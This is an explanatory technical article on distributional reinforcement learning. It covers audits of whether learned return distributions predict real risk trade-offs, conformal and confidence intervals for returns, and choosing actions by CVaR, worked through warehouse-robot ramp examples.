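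Researchers can't return a real robot to exactly the same state a thousand times, so they usually collect one outcome from each of many states and check calibration over all of them together. This can hide serious errors in the predictions for individual states.

Suppose every doorway in the warehouse has two ramps, one clear and one icy. The robot never falls on the clear ramps and falls 10% of the time on the icy ones. One model predicts a 5% chance of a fall on every ramp. If the robot uses both kinds equally often, it falls on 5% of its crossings, so the model is perfectly calibrated on average, but its predictions don't help the robot choose between the ramps.

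A second model predicts 1% for clear ramps and 30% for icy ones. It is badly calibrated, but a robot that uses it always picks the right ramp. Its errors are also easy to correct by replacing 30% with 10% and 1% with 0. The first model can't be corrected this way because it gives the same number for both kinds of ramp.

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, therefore tested predicted distributions at the decisions where they would matter. The test starts from the two actions with the highest predicted average returns and measures how far the prediction implies a trade-off of risk between them:

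$$\Delta = W_1(Z_1,Z_2)-|\mu_1-\mu_2|$$

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages. Prasad calls Δ the excess Wasserstein gap. These are its values when the alternative to the ramp is the corridor, which always returns 10:

| Returns of the ramp | W₁ | Gap between averages | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 or 14, with equal chance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
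| 12, or −28 in 1% of runs | 2.36 | 1.6 | 0.76 |
| 12, or −28 in 5% of runs | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

The excess is 0 exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. In the second row, the ramp is less predictable than the corridor, but even its worst return is better, so caution is no reason to avoid it. In the third row, the ramp is ahead by 2 at 99% of the quantile levels and behind by 38 at the other 1%, which gives the corridor an advantage of 0.01 × 38 = 0.38. The excess is always twice the smaller of the two advantages, so here it is 0.76. This ramp has the better average return, but someone who fears falls might still avoid it.

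Computed from the model's predictions, the excess gives the predicted trade-off. Computed from many real runs, it gives the actual one.

### Two audits that went wrong

A programming error in Prasad's first attempt at this comparison made every predicted trade-off look false. To restart from a state, the program copied the whole simulator, including its random number generator. Every rollout from that state therefore replayed the same future, and the real returns had no spread. The program gave no error message, and Prasad noticed the problem only because a game in which objects appear at random was behaving deterministically. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes this.

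The next attempt erred in the other direction and seemed to confirm two thirds of the predicted trade-offs. It didn't account for chance differences between samples from the same distribution. Suppose an action returns 0, 1 or 2, and two samples of two runs each give {0, 2} and {1, 1}. Their averages are equal, but each pair of sorted values differs by 1, so the excess is 1 and the action seems to have a trade-off with itself.

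This noise floor shrinks slowly with more runs, in proportion to one over the square root of their number. In one Breakout state with very variable returns, comparing two sets of 200 returns from the same action gave an average excess of about 0.07, and one comparison in twenty exceeded 0.22. Prasad had counted any excess above 0.05 as real. With 2,000 returns the floor is about 3.2 times lower but still too high to ignore.

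### The audit of 33 agents

The final version covered QR-DQN, C51 and implicit quantile networks (IQN). Prasad trained them on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of small, simplified Atari games. At each step the game repeated the agent's previous action with probability 10%, which adds chance. There were five training runs per game for QR-DQN and three each for C51 and IQN, which makes 33 runs. For each run, the audit went as follows:

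1. Let the agent play, collect 2,000 different states and rank them by predicted excess.
2. Pick 49 states from all parts of the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%.
3. For each state and each of the two best actions, run 2,000 rollouts. Each starts with that action and then follows the agent's policy without random exploration.
4. Compute the real excess and compare it with the predicted one.

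Prasad counted a trade-off as confirmed if the real excess was larger than chance would produce, judged by comparing two halves of a single action's rollouts, and as refuted if the predicted excess was above the 97.5th percentile of the real excess values obtained by resampling the rollouts. Many cases were neither, because a small predicted trade-off is hard to disprove. Since so many tests would produce some positive verdicts by luck, Prasad also applied a correction that limits the expected share of positive verdicts that are false to 10%.

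The table shows what percentage of the predicted trade-offs in the top 2% of the ranking the audit refuted:

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84 | 84 | 66 |
| C51 | 81 | 95 | 57 |
| IQN | 64 | 79 | 40 |

The figures in the rest of the ranking were between 5% and 20%. The audit confirmed a trade-off in none of the 1,617 states. The correlation between predicted and real excess was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every agent and game.

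The clearest failures occurred in Breakout states where the agent had already missed the ball. All 2,000 rollouts gave the same return, whichever action came first, yet the network predicted two wide distributions with an excess of up to 0.44. A fifth of QR-DQN's top-ranked Breakout states were like this.

Hidden information could explain some of the wrong predictions, since two situations that look alike on the screen may have different futures. Prasad checked this by saving up to 16 copies of the simulator for each state and measuring how much the average return varied between them. Among states where it varied little, the audit still refuted 80% of QR-DQN's top trade-offs in Breakout and 91% in Asterix. In Seaquest, the average return varied this little for only one top-ranked state.

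Part of the difference between the top-ranked predictions and the rest comes from the test itself, because only large predictions can be clearly too large. To isolate this effect, Prasad shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among the audited states of each run and repeated the tests. The audit refuted 81% of the shuffled top predictions, compared with 79% of the real ones, so the networks were no better than chance at assigning their largest predicted trade-offs to the right states.

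But if hardly any state has a real trade-off, the correlation has to be close to zero no matter where the networks predict trade-offs. Real trade-offs are plausibly rare, because the two futures differ in only one action and the policy can often correct a poor move on the next step. The MinAtar results therefore show that the networks predicted trade-offs that did not exist, but not whether they would have recognised real ones.

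### A test with known risks

Prasad built RiskyGrid for that purpose. It is a ten-step corridor where the agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble at each step. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and the gamble gives 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The agent can see g, which varies between 0 and 2 from column to column. Both actions have the same average reward, so when g is above 0 they differ only in risk. If g is 0.5, the gamble gives 0 or 1, and the excess for that step alone is 0.5.

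Prasad trained QR-DQN three times on this task and ran the same audit. The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and in the other four g was 0, so there was no trade-off to confirm. The correlation between predicted and real excess was 0.92. In a second version of the task, g was at most 0.4, close to the size of the false trade-offs in MinAtar. The audit confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs at every level of g, down to 0.05, and the correlation was 0.89.

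This shows that the audit can detect real risk, and that QR-DQN can learn trade-offs when they are real, visible and nearby. A game with faint risks among many other sources of variation would be a harder test, but Prasad had no such game with known right answers.

### Did the predictions help to pick the safer action?

A false trade-off does no harm if the agent still makes the right choice. Prasad used the same rollouts to check whether it does. The table covers the top-ranked states where the two actions clearly differed in real CVaR at 10% (the average of the worst tenth of returns). It compares choosing the safer action by higher predicted CVaR with choosing it by higher predicted average return, which ignores risk.

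| Agent and game | States | Right choice by predicted CVaR | Right choice by predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% |

In Breakout, choosing actions by QR-DQN's predicted CVaR worked better than choosing by its predicted average. The real CVaR of the chosen actions was on average 0.20 below the best available, compared with 1.36 when choosing by the average. In Seaquest, choosing by predicted CVaR was worse, with a loss of 0.65 compared with 0.30. IQN's predicted CVaR also helped in Breakout (79% against 42% for the average), but it was no better than chance in Seaquest and worse than the average in Asterix (47% against 73%). For C51, choosing by the average was better in all three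 games.

Despite the success in Breakout, the network may still predict false trade-offs between actions. If one action is better than another at every quantile, it also has the higher CVaR. A network can rank the two correctly by CVaR while wrongly predicting that their distributions cross, so that each action appears better at some quantiles.

These samples are small. QR-DQN's 34% in Seaquest means 12 right choices out of 35, and random guessing would do that badly about one time in 22. The comparison included several agents and games, so one such result could be luck. For CVaR at 25%, though, the figure was 24%, and guessing would do that badly less than one time in 1,000. Prasad found no way for a user to tell in advance whether the predictions for a game would help or mislead.

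### Where the false trade-offs come from

More training did not remove the problem. In Breakout, the audit refuted 81% of QR-DQN's top trade-offs after 500,000 training steps and 83% after 3 million, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 runs, agents with higher scores did not make more accurate predictions.

The false trade-offs also varied between training runs. When one QR-DQN agent predicted a large trade-off in a state, the other four agents trained on the same game typically predicted an excess only about 4% as large. This suggests that the trade-offs are largely noise from training. Ranking states by predicted excess then puts the largest errors at the top, where a user looking for risky decisions would start.

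Rowland and colleagues proved that quantile learning can settle on a wrong distribution even under ideal conditions. But C51 doesn't have that flaw, and it failed in the same way. Prasad therefore suspects a cause common to all three agents, each of which trains a neural network on its own predictions while the policy keeps changing. That can't be the whole explanation, because QR-DQN also learned this way on RiskyGrid and predicted the risks there well. Some feature of the games, such as longer runs or more varied states, probably makes the errors worse.

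### Three repairs that did not work

Prasad first trained QR-DQN to choose actions by its own predicted CVaR at 25% instead of the average. The agents scored well, but the audit refuted 88% to 98% of their top trade-offs and confirmed none. Depending on the lower tail of their predictions does not seem to have made the agents learn that tail more accurately.

The second repair was an ensemble of five networks whose quantiles Prasad averaged. Since each network makes different errors, averaging should cancel some of them. It did so to a degree that varied by game:

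| Top trade-offs refuted | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Ensemble of five | 81% | 98% | 57% |

The ensemble also led to the only eight confirmed trade-offs in MinAtar, all in Breakout. The correlation with the real excess remained weak, at 0.14 or less.

For the third repair, recalibration, Prasad fitted a rule that converts each predicted excess into a corrected one, so that a larger prediction never gets a smaller corrected value, and tested it on states held back from the fitting. On the control tasks, the rule removed all the refuted predictions and kept 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, the only rule that reduced the refutations shrank the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size, which left no predicted trade-off large enough to count. That rule passed the test in the same way as the model that gives every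 ramp a 5% chance of a fall.

Shrinking everything was close to the right answer in these games because they contained few real trade-offs. Still, the result shows that the large predictions carried no usable information about where the risk was. The same architecture could fit the real return distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly, so the size of the network isn't the limitation.

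Prasad also tried to spot the false trade-offs using 13 features of the shape of the predicted distributions, but this worked no better than distrusting the largest predictions.

Other repairs haven't been tested against real returns. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) adjusts an agent's quantiles during training so that they cover 90% of the targets. The agent scored well on MinAtar, but the targets are bootstrapped, so covering 90% of them doesn't guarantee covering 90% of real returns.

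### How far the audit reaches

Most of the evidence comes from three small games. Prasad also audited two QR-DQN agents that others had trained on full Atari games, one on Breakout and one on Seaquest, using 1,000 rollouts per action. The audit refuted all 14 of the top trade-offs in Breakout and 2 of 14 in Seaquest, where the predicted trade-offs were tiny. It confirmed none in either game. The agents had trained without randomly repeated actions but faced them in the audit, so Prasad treats the result as a measurement of the false spread, not as an independent replication.

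The rollouts followed policies that always take the highest-rated action, so the findings may not carry over to policies that choose at random. The audit also compares only the two actions with the highest predicted averages. In a warehouse, the important comparison might be with a third action that is slow but safe.

Finally, the excess doesn't measure errors that affect both actions equally. If a model predicts returns that are 5 too high for both the ramp and the corridor, the excess and the choice stay the same. But a manager who used the model to find the chance of a return below zero would get a wrong answer. Finding such errors requires comparing each predicted distribution with real returns separately.

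### Other accuracy tests

Haußmann and Kandemir did this for agents trained on simulated walking and running tasks. They froze each policy and compared the predicted distributions with real returns. These are the results for IQN:

| Task | Predicted spread relative to real spread | Real returns inside the predicted 80% interval | The same after correcting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 times | 5% | 97% |
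| Walker2d | 4.9 times | 46% | 100% |
| Hopper | 11.2 times | 24% | 100% |
| Ant | 1.2 times | 27% | 85% |

The predicted distributions were too wide, yet most real returns still fell outside the predicted interval because its centre was wrong. One cause is that the agent trains two critics and uses the lower estimate as its target. This is a standard precaution against overestimating returns, but it biases the predicted averages. Haußmann and Kandemir's own critic had a more accurate spread, between 0.7 and 3 times the real one, but its intervals were also misplaced and contained only 1% to 20% of the returns.

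Simpler problems give better results. In the original QR-DQN work, Dabney and colleagues learned the quantiles for a fixed policy in a small windy grid, with a separate table entry for each state. The learned distributions were close to those from 1,000 rollouts per state. Groom and colleagues tested C51 and IQN on deciding when to replace a machine, where the aim was the best CVaR at 10%. Both algorithms found the best policy, but their critics learned from targets that the experimenters could sample afresh as often as they liked, which is easier than learning from single recorded steps.

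In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues (2021) used a small grid world with random movements to compare learned distributions with rollouts of the best policy, which all the agents had learned. C51's distributions were satisfactory. Even in this small environment, QR-DQN, IQN and a third quantile method predicted the average correctly but lost the separate peaks. Théate and colleagues therefore advise against using such quantile methods for decisions about risk.

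The proposed explanation is that these methods, like FlowIQN, average the quantiles of the possible next states instead of mixing the distributions. But QR-DQN's published rule targets the mixture, so the explanation is less certain than the observation.

Debes and Tuytelaars found that a distribution learned with a Wasserstein loss on their chain of states could collapse while its average stayed about right.

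C51's results varied between tests. It was the most accurate critic in Groom and colleagues' comparison on a robot-arm task and did well in Théate and colleagues' grid, but it did no better than the others in Prasad's audit. The tests used different measures, which may explain the variation. A predicted distribution can be close to the true one overall and still have errors larger than the difference between two actions. For example, if two actions both always return 10, predicting "always 10" for one and "9.6 or 10.4" for the other is nearly right for each, but it creates a false trade-off of 0.4 between them.

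Some predictions closely match observed frequencies. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) used a conformal method, which corrects predictions using real outcomes, to estimate the probability that a policy would reach a target chosen by the user. The average gap between stated and observed probabilities was 1.3 percentage points in the game StarCraft 2 and 0.4 points in a second simulation, Tamarisk. Because these figures are averages over many predictions, they do not show whether the same forecasts could identify the safer of two actions.

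## Prediction intervals with coverage guarantees

Conformal prediction is the usual statistical method for correcting badly placed intervals, such as those of the implicit quantile network on HalfCheetah. It uses a few real returns to turn any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage, without retraining the model or knowing what is wrong with it. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the interval.

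### Conformal prediction with 19 errors

Suppose a model predicts the warehouse robot's return, and we hold back 19 runs from its training. For each of these runs, we calculate the error, the absolute difference between the predicted and the real return. For a target coverage of 90%, we take the 18th smallest error. If that error is 4 and the model predicts 12 for a new run, the interval is 8 to 16.

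If the new run is like the 19 held-out runs, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest held-out error is therefore 18/20, or 90%. With n held-out errors and a target of 1 − α, the right rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than nine held-out errors, the rank for a 90% target exceeds n, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

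This argument doesn't depend on the model's quality. A poor model makes large errors, so its intervals are wide, but they still cover at least 90% of new returns.

Using the absolute error gives every state an interval of the same width. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) instead starts from predicted quantiles and measures how far each real outcome lies outside the predicted range. If the range is 6 to 14, a return of 17 scores 3, and a return of 10, which is inside it by 4, scores −4. If the 18th smallest score is 3, the method extends every range by 3 at both ends. States with unpredictable returns therefore keep wider intervals.

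Both versions assume that the data are exchangeable, which means that the 20 runs would be equally probable in any order. Complete, independent runs of one policy satisfy this if their starting states come from the same distribution. Recorded reinforcement learning data often break the assumption or lack the returns that the method needs:

- The recording may stop too early. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first 30 steps carry only 26% of the total weight of all rewards, so a 30-step record leaves most of the return unknown.
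- Neighbouring steps of a run share most of their later rewards, so 1,000 steps from one run tell us much less than 1,000 separate runs.
- The recorded states come from all stages of a run, while the new case may be at the start of one. A different policy may also have collected the data.

### Completing and reweighting the returns

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, address all three problems. Their method works as follows:

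1. Split the data into a training part and a calibration part. Learn a return distribution for each state from the training part, for example by quantile temporal-difference learning.
2. Draw a random subsample of the calibration states. States that are more common among new cases than in the calibration data get a proportionally higher chance of selection.
3. For each selected state, add up the next k observed rewards. Replace the rest of the return with a random sample from the learned distribution for the state reached after k steps.
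4. Calculate the absolute difference between this completed return and the predicted average, and find the conformal error as before.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and combine the resulting intervals.

For step 3, suppose k is 2, γ is 0.8, the observed rewards are −1 and −1, and the sampled return is 15. The completed return is −1 − 0.8 + 0.64 × 15 = 7.8. If the model predicted 10, the error is 2.2.

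The weights in step 2 correct for the difference between recorded and new states. If a kind of state makes up 10% of new cases but 5% of the calibration data, its weight is 2. Gan and colleagues estimate these ratios by training a classifier to distinguish new cases from calibration data. If another policy collected the data, they also multiply the weight, for each of the k actions, by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. Drawing a random subsample also makes the selected states less likely to be neighbours from the same run.

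Step 5 reduces the influence of any one random draw. A setting ξ between 0 and 1 controls this step. With a 90% target and ξ = 0.8, each separate interval has a target coverage of 92%, because 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The final interval contains every value that lies in at least 20% of the separate intervals. If each separate interval misses the true return with a probability of at most 8%, then on average at most 8% of them miss it. The chance that 80% or more of them miss it is therefore at most 0.08/0.8 = 10%.

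### What the coverage bound allows

Gan and colleagues proved that, as the calibration set grows, the coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|\hat w-w|-\sqrt{2L\,\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[W]}$$

The first part, 1 − α, is the target coverage. The next term is half the average error of the estimated weights ŵ, where the true weights w average 1. If the estimates are off by 0.1 on average, coverage can fall 5 percentage points below the target.

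The last term comes from the model's share of the completed returns. W is the largest Wasserstein distance, over all states, between the learned and true return distributions. The factor γᵏ appears because k steps of discounting shrink the model's contribution. L is the maximum probability density of the returns. L matters because, where returns are densely packed, a small shift in the distribution can move many of them across the edge of the interval.

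The bound can be very loose. Suppose the weights are perfect, L is 0.1, W is 0.5 and γ is 0.8. For a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is 65% with k = 2 and 72% with k = 5. Guaranteeing 85% takes 17 observed steps.

Using more observed steps reduces the dependence on the model, but the completed returns then contain more of the chance variation in single runs, and the action ratios become harder to estimate because there are more of them to multiply. If k covers the whole run, the method uses complete recorded returns.

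The theorem also requires the returns to have a density, so it doesn't apply to the ramp, whose return is always either 12 or −28. Gan and colleagues write that the condition is unnecessary for such returns, but their proof relies on it.

### Tests against raw quantile intervals

In the first test, an agent moved between two states with random rewards. The data consisted of 400 runs of 30 steps, and γ was 0.8. When another policy had collected the data, its probabilities of switching states were 0.4 and 0.8, while those of the new policy were 0.5 and 0.7. These are the results for a 90% target, averaged over 100 repetitions with ξ = 0.8:

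| Observed steps k | Coverage, same policy | Interval length | Coverage, other policy | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.8 | 87% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.2 | 91% | 8.1 |
| 3 | 91% | 8.6 | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5 | 92% | 9.0 | 93% | 8.9 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.5 | 94% | 9.3 |

Intervals taken directly from the 20 learned quantiles covered too few returns. Gan and colleagues recommend two or three observed steps because more made the intervals longer than necessary. They say this is partly because weights are hard to estimate for a different policy. But coverage rose just as much when the policy was the same, so the action ratios can't be the main cause.

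In the second test, the state was two continuous numbers, and a neural network learned the quantiles. Coverage was again close to 90% for every k from 1 to 5, with or without a change of policy, and the raw quantile intervals again covered too few returns.

In the third test, Mountain Car, a car must build momentum to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top. The conformal intervals had close to 90% coverage here too, but their coverage and length varied more between repetitions. The baseline was a smoothed distribution estimated from rollouts, so this test doesn't show that the method can correct learned quantiles in such a task.

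In the first two tests, Gan and colleagues chose ξ by checking candidate values against accurate returns from long simulated runs. A user with only short recordings would have to pick ξ without this check. The choice matters: in the two-state test with k = 2 and the same policy, moving ξ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the coverage from 95% to 90% and the interval length from 10.2 to 8.2.

### Why long runs make the weights unstable

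Zhang and colleagues had earlier developed a method for data from another policy that doesn't use a model to complete returns. They start with a single decision. Suppose the old policy took the ramp 90% of the time and the corridor 10%, and the new policy would take each half the time. Drawing an action from the new policy for every record and keeping only the records where it matches the recorded action would still leave data that is 90% ramp crossings, because 45% of all records would be kept as ramp crossings and 5% as corridor trips.

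Zhang and colleagues instead draw actions from an artificial policy whose probabilities are proportional to the new policy's probabilities divided by the old policy's. Here the ratios are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the ramp and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the corridor, so the artificial policy takes the ramp 10% of the time and the corridor 90% of the time. Matching ramp crossings then make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of all records, and matching corridor trips make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, which gives the same even split as the new policy. A further weight corrects for some states keeping more of their records than others.

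If the old policy's probabilities are known, the coverage guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the model of the outcomes is wrong. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment on a short-video platform, where a policy decided which users would see a pop-up recommending the search function. The outcome was how often a user searched. The target coverage was 90%, and four versions of the method covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of the outcomes.

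With several decisions, a record is useful only if every action matches. In the ramp example, 18% of records match on one decision. At that rate, about 65 of 2,000 records would match on two decisions, and fewer than one would be expected to match on five.

Keeping all the records and weighting them helps less as the number of decisions grows. Each ramp crossing multiplies a record's weight by 0.56, and each corridor trip multiplies it by 5. After ten decisions, the weights range from 0.003 to nearly 10 million, so a few unusual records can determine the interval. By a standard rule of thumb, 2,000 weighted records are about as informative as 259 unweighted ones after two decisions, 12 after five and less than one after ten. Zhang and colleagues tested up to five decisions and found coverage generally close to the target, but they warn that the method is inefficient over long horizons and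 leave this problem open.

Gan and colleagues avoid it by multiplying only k ratios and using the learned distribution for the rest of the run. However, their two-state test was easy because the two policies were so similar. By the same rule of thumb, weighting the actions over eight steps would reduce the data's value by at most about 40%.

### Confidence intervals for a learned distribution

A prediction interval is meant to contain a single future return, so it must account for the variation between runs, which a confidence interval leaves out. A confidence interval is meant to contain a fixed property of the return distribution, such as its average or CVaR, and its width reflects how precisely the data determine that property. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, intervals built from standard estimates of the average return covered far too few individual outcomes.

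Three papers from July and August 2026 provide confidence intervals for learned return distributions. All three assume a fixed policy, finitely many states and actions, a separate estimate for each state, and rewards within a known range. None covers neural networks or continuous states such as a robot's joint angles.

The July paper, *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gives a confidence interval for the average of any smooth function of the return. The method requires a simulator that can produce samples for every state and action. In a two-state test with a target coverage of 95%, actual coverage was 83% to 86% with 10 samples and 93% to 97% with 100 or more. The paper also proves that, with enough data, no well-behaved estimator of the quantiles has a smaller variance than the one it uses.

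But the intervals are for the distribution that quantile learning converges to, which can differ from the true one. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, a confidence interval would therefore shrink around the wrong average. The July paper excludes that example by requiring rewards that vary continuously. Under this condition, it proves that the largest quantile error goes to zero as the number of quantiles grows. Some error can remain when the number of quantiles is fixed.

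In *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) make similar assumptions about the rewards but allow the agent to learn step by step, from a simulator or from one long run that keeps returning to every state. Their first method calculates the uncertainty from how much the running average of the estimates moved during training, so it doesn't need to store the data. The interval's length shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates.

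This interval is valid only at a time fixed in advance. If someone checks it every day and stops when the result looks good, the true coverage can be lower than stated. The second method gives intervals that are valid at all times simultaneously. It tests each candidate set of quantiles by betting against it. If a candidate is correct, the right share of targets falls below each quantile on average, so the bets have no expected profit. For 95% confidence, the method rejects a candidate once the bets have multiplied the initial stake by 40. The resulting intervals are longer by a factor that grows with √(log log T), and Cheng and Zhang proved that no method valid at all times can avoid this factor in general. Their intervals are also for the limit of quantile learning.

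*Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that learns the full return distribution without bins or a fixed number of quantiles. The method runs many copies of the learner on the same data. At each step, each copy independently ignores the observation or gives it double weight, with equal probability. The differences between the copies show how much the estimate would vary with new data. This gives confidence intervals for the true variance, CVaR and quantiles of the return from one run of the policy.

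The intervals for quantiles need returns with a continuous density, while those for CVaR need only a unique quantile at the chosen level. The ramp meets the CVaR requirement at 10% but not at 5%, because exactly 5% of its returns are below any number between −28 and 12. The number of values to store can also grow very quickly, as in Munos's example, so a usable version of the method would probably have to approximate the distributions, and the proofs don't cover approximations.

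### Average coverage and single decisions

The conformal guarantee is an average over new cases, so it has the same weakness as calibration on average. Suppose 92% of the robot's ramps are clear, and returns there are always within 1 of the prediction. The other 8% are icy, and returns there are always 20 away from the prediction. With enough calibration data, a 90% target gives an interval of plus or minus 1, which covers every return on the clear ramps and none on the icy ones.

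If the warehouse knows which ramps are icy, it can calibrate the two groups separately, with at least nine errors for each. But in a continuous state space, we can't determine the coverage in one exact state from the data unless nearby states behave alike. Gan and colleagues use the same interval width in every state, although their method would also work with scores based on quantiles. For single decisions, Zhang and colleagues proved that intervals based on quantiles approach the ideal interval for each state. This result holds only if the learned quantiles converge to the true ones, and people usually use conformal prediction because the learned quantiles may not converge.

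Even an interval with correct coverage in a given state may not help in choosing an action. The original ramp, for example, has a 5% chance of a fall and an average return of 10. If the model predicts 10, the error is 2 after a successful crossing and 38 after a fall. With plenty of data, a 90% target gives an interval of 8 to 12, which covers 95% of returns but none of the falls. A 96% target gives an interval of −28 to 48, which includes the falls but also returns up to 36 points higher than any the ramp can produce.

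Long intervals also make actions harder to compare, because they overlap. With the length of 8.2 from the two-state test, an action with an average return of 10 would have an interval of 5.9 to 14.1, and one with an average of 11.6 would have an interval of 7.5 to 15.7. The second action could be reliably better on average, but the intervals alone don't show it. More data wouldn't separate them if their length comes from randomness in the environment.

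If the robot uses the intervals to choose its actions, it follows a new policy, and the guarantee for the old one no longer applies. Gan and colleagues leave the extension from evaluating a policy to improving one for future work.

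## Choosing actions by their worst outcomes

Suppose the warehouse robot can take the corridor, which always returns 10, or a ramp, which returns 12 on 99 crossings out of 100 and −28 on the other, when the robot falls. Given both return distributions, the robot can choose a route in several ways.

The robot can rank its actions by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of each action's worst outcomes. With a share of 10%, a tenth of the ramp's worst outcomes are −28 and the rest are 12, so the ramp scores 0.1 × (−28) + 0.9 × 12 = 8. The corridor scores higher, so the robot takes it.

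It can also limit the probability of a stated loss, then pick the action with the highest average return among those that meet the limit. If the manager accepts a 2% chance of a return below zero, the ramp meets the limit, and its average of 11.6 is higher than the corridor's 10. This limit doesn't depend on how bad the loss is, so some methods limit the CVaR of a separate cost signal instead. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a quantile network learns the distribution of a run's total cost, and the method computes the CVaR from its quantiles.

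If every action exceeds the limit, the robot can use a fallback, such as stopping and calling a worker. The limit has to fit the period the prediction covers. With a limit of 2% per crossing, a robot that makes 50 crossings can have a 64% chance of at least one fall.

All of these rules depend on accurate predictions of the bad tail of the outcome distribution. In Prasad's audit, choosing between two actions by a trained agent's predicted CVaR often meant choosing the riskier one.

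### Why the best choice at each step can be wrong for the whole run

Choosing the action with the highest expected return from the current state onward also maximizes expected return over the whole run, but the same approach does not always maximize CVaR.

Suppose the robot first fetches a parcel, which earns 10 points if it is easy to reach and 0 if it is hard, with equal chance. At a doorway, the robot then chooses between the corridor, which earns 10, and a shortcut, which earns 20 if it is clear and 4 if it is blocked, again with equal chance. Rewards are not discounted, and the manager wants the highest CVaR at 50%, which is the average score over the worst half of runs.

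At the doorway, the corridor has a CVaR of 10 and the shortcut has a CVaR of 4. A robot that picks the best CVaR afresh at each step therefore always takes the corridor. But that isn't the best policy for the whole run:

| Policy at the doorway | Four equally likely totals | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the corridor | 10, 10, 20, 20 | 10 |
| Always the shortcut | 4, 20, 14, 30 | 9 |
| Shortcut only after an easy parcel | 10, 10, 14, 30 | 10 |
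| Shortcut only after a hard parcel | 4, 20, 20, 20 | 12 |

After a hard parcel, the corridor always gives a total of 10, which is in the worst half of runs anyway. The shortcut gives either 4 or 20, which average 12. After an easy parcel, the corridor always gives a total of 20, and the shortcut could reduce it to 14.

The doorway looks the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot follow the best rule. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because if the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its CVaR is 10 − p.

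Another approach applies CVaR recursively, averaging the worst share of the next step's values at each step. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) calls this nested risk, as opposed to the static risk of the whole run. For "always the shortcut", the worst half at the doorway is a payment of 4. That makes the total 4 or 14, and the worst half of those is 4. But 4 is the average of the worst quarter of runs, rather than the worst half. With more steps, the calculation concentrates on ever rarer outcomes, which is one reason nested policies are often too cautious. Muni and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that earlier distributional agents designed for CVaR optimise neither the nested nor the static version.

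Whole-run CVaR is not always what people want, though. The policy that scores 12 gambles when a run is going badly, and a quarter of its runs end at 4. A manager who finds that unacceptable should use a CVaR that averages a smaller share of runs. Over the worst 25%, always taking the corridor scores 10, while the gambling policy scores 4.

### Carrying the reward so far

Ávila Pires and colleagues make whole-run CVaR solvable step by step by adding a running total, the stock, to the state. The idea comes from a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott and rests on another formula for CVaR:

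$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_b\left\{b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(b-Z,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

Here b is a target for the return, and the expectation is the average shortfall below that target. For a fixed target, the best policy has the smallest average shortfall. The agent can find that policy one step at a time if it knows how much more return it needs to reach the target.

In the parcel example, the right target is 20. After a hard parcel, the robot still needs 20. The corridor leaves it 10 short. The shortcut leaves it 0 or 16 short, an average of 8, so the robot takes the shortcut. After an easy parcel, it needs only 10. The corridor leaves no shortfall and the shortcut leaves an average of 3, so the robot takes the corridor. The average shortfall over all runs is 4, and the CVaR is 20 − 4/0.5 = 12.

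The stock c starts at minus the target and changes with each reward r:

$$c'=\frac{c+r}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by the discount factor γ converts the missing amount into the next step's units. For example, if 20 points are missing and the robot earns 2, then 18 are still missing in the current step's units. If γ is 0.9, that is 18 / 0.9 = 20 points in the next step's units.

Distributional dynamic programming repeats the following update for every state and stock:

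1. Compute each action's return distribution from the current distributions for the next states and stocks.
2. Add the stock to every return and score the result by the chosen objective, here the average shortfall.
3. Keep the distribution of the best action.

Nobody knows the right target beforehand, so the last step is to try a range of starting stocks and use the one with the highest CVaR.

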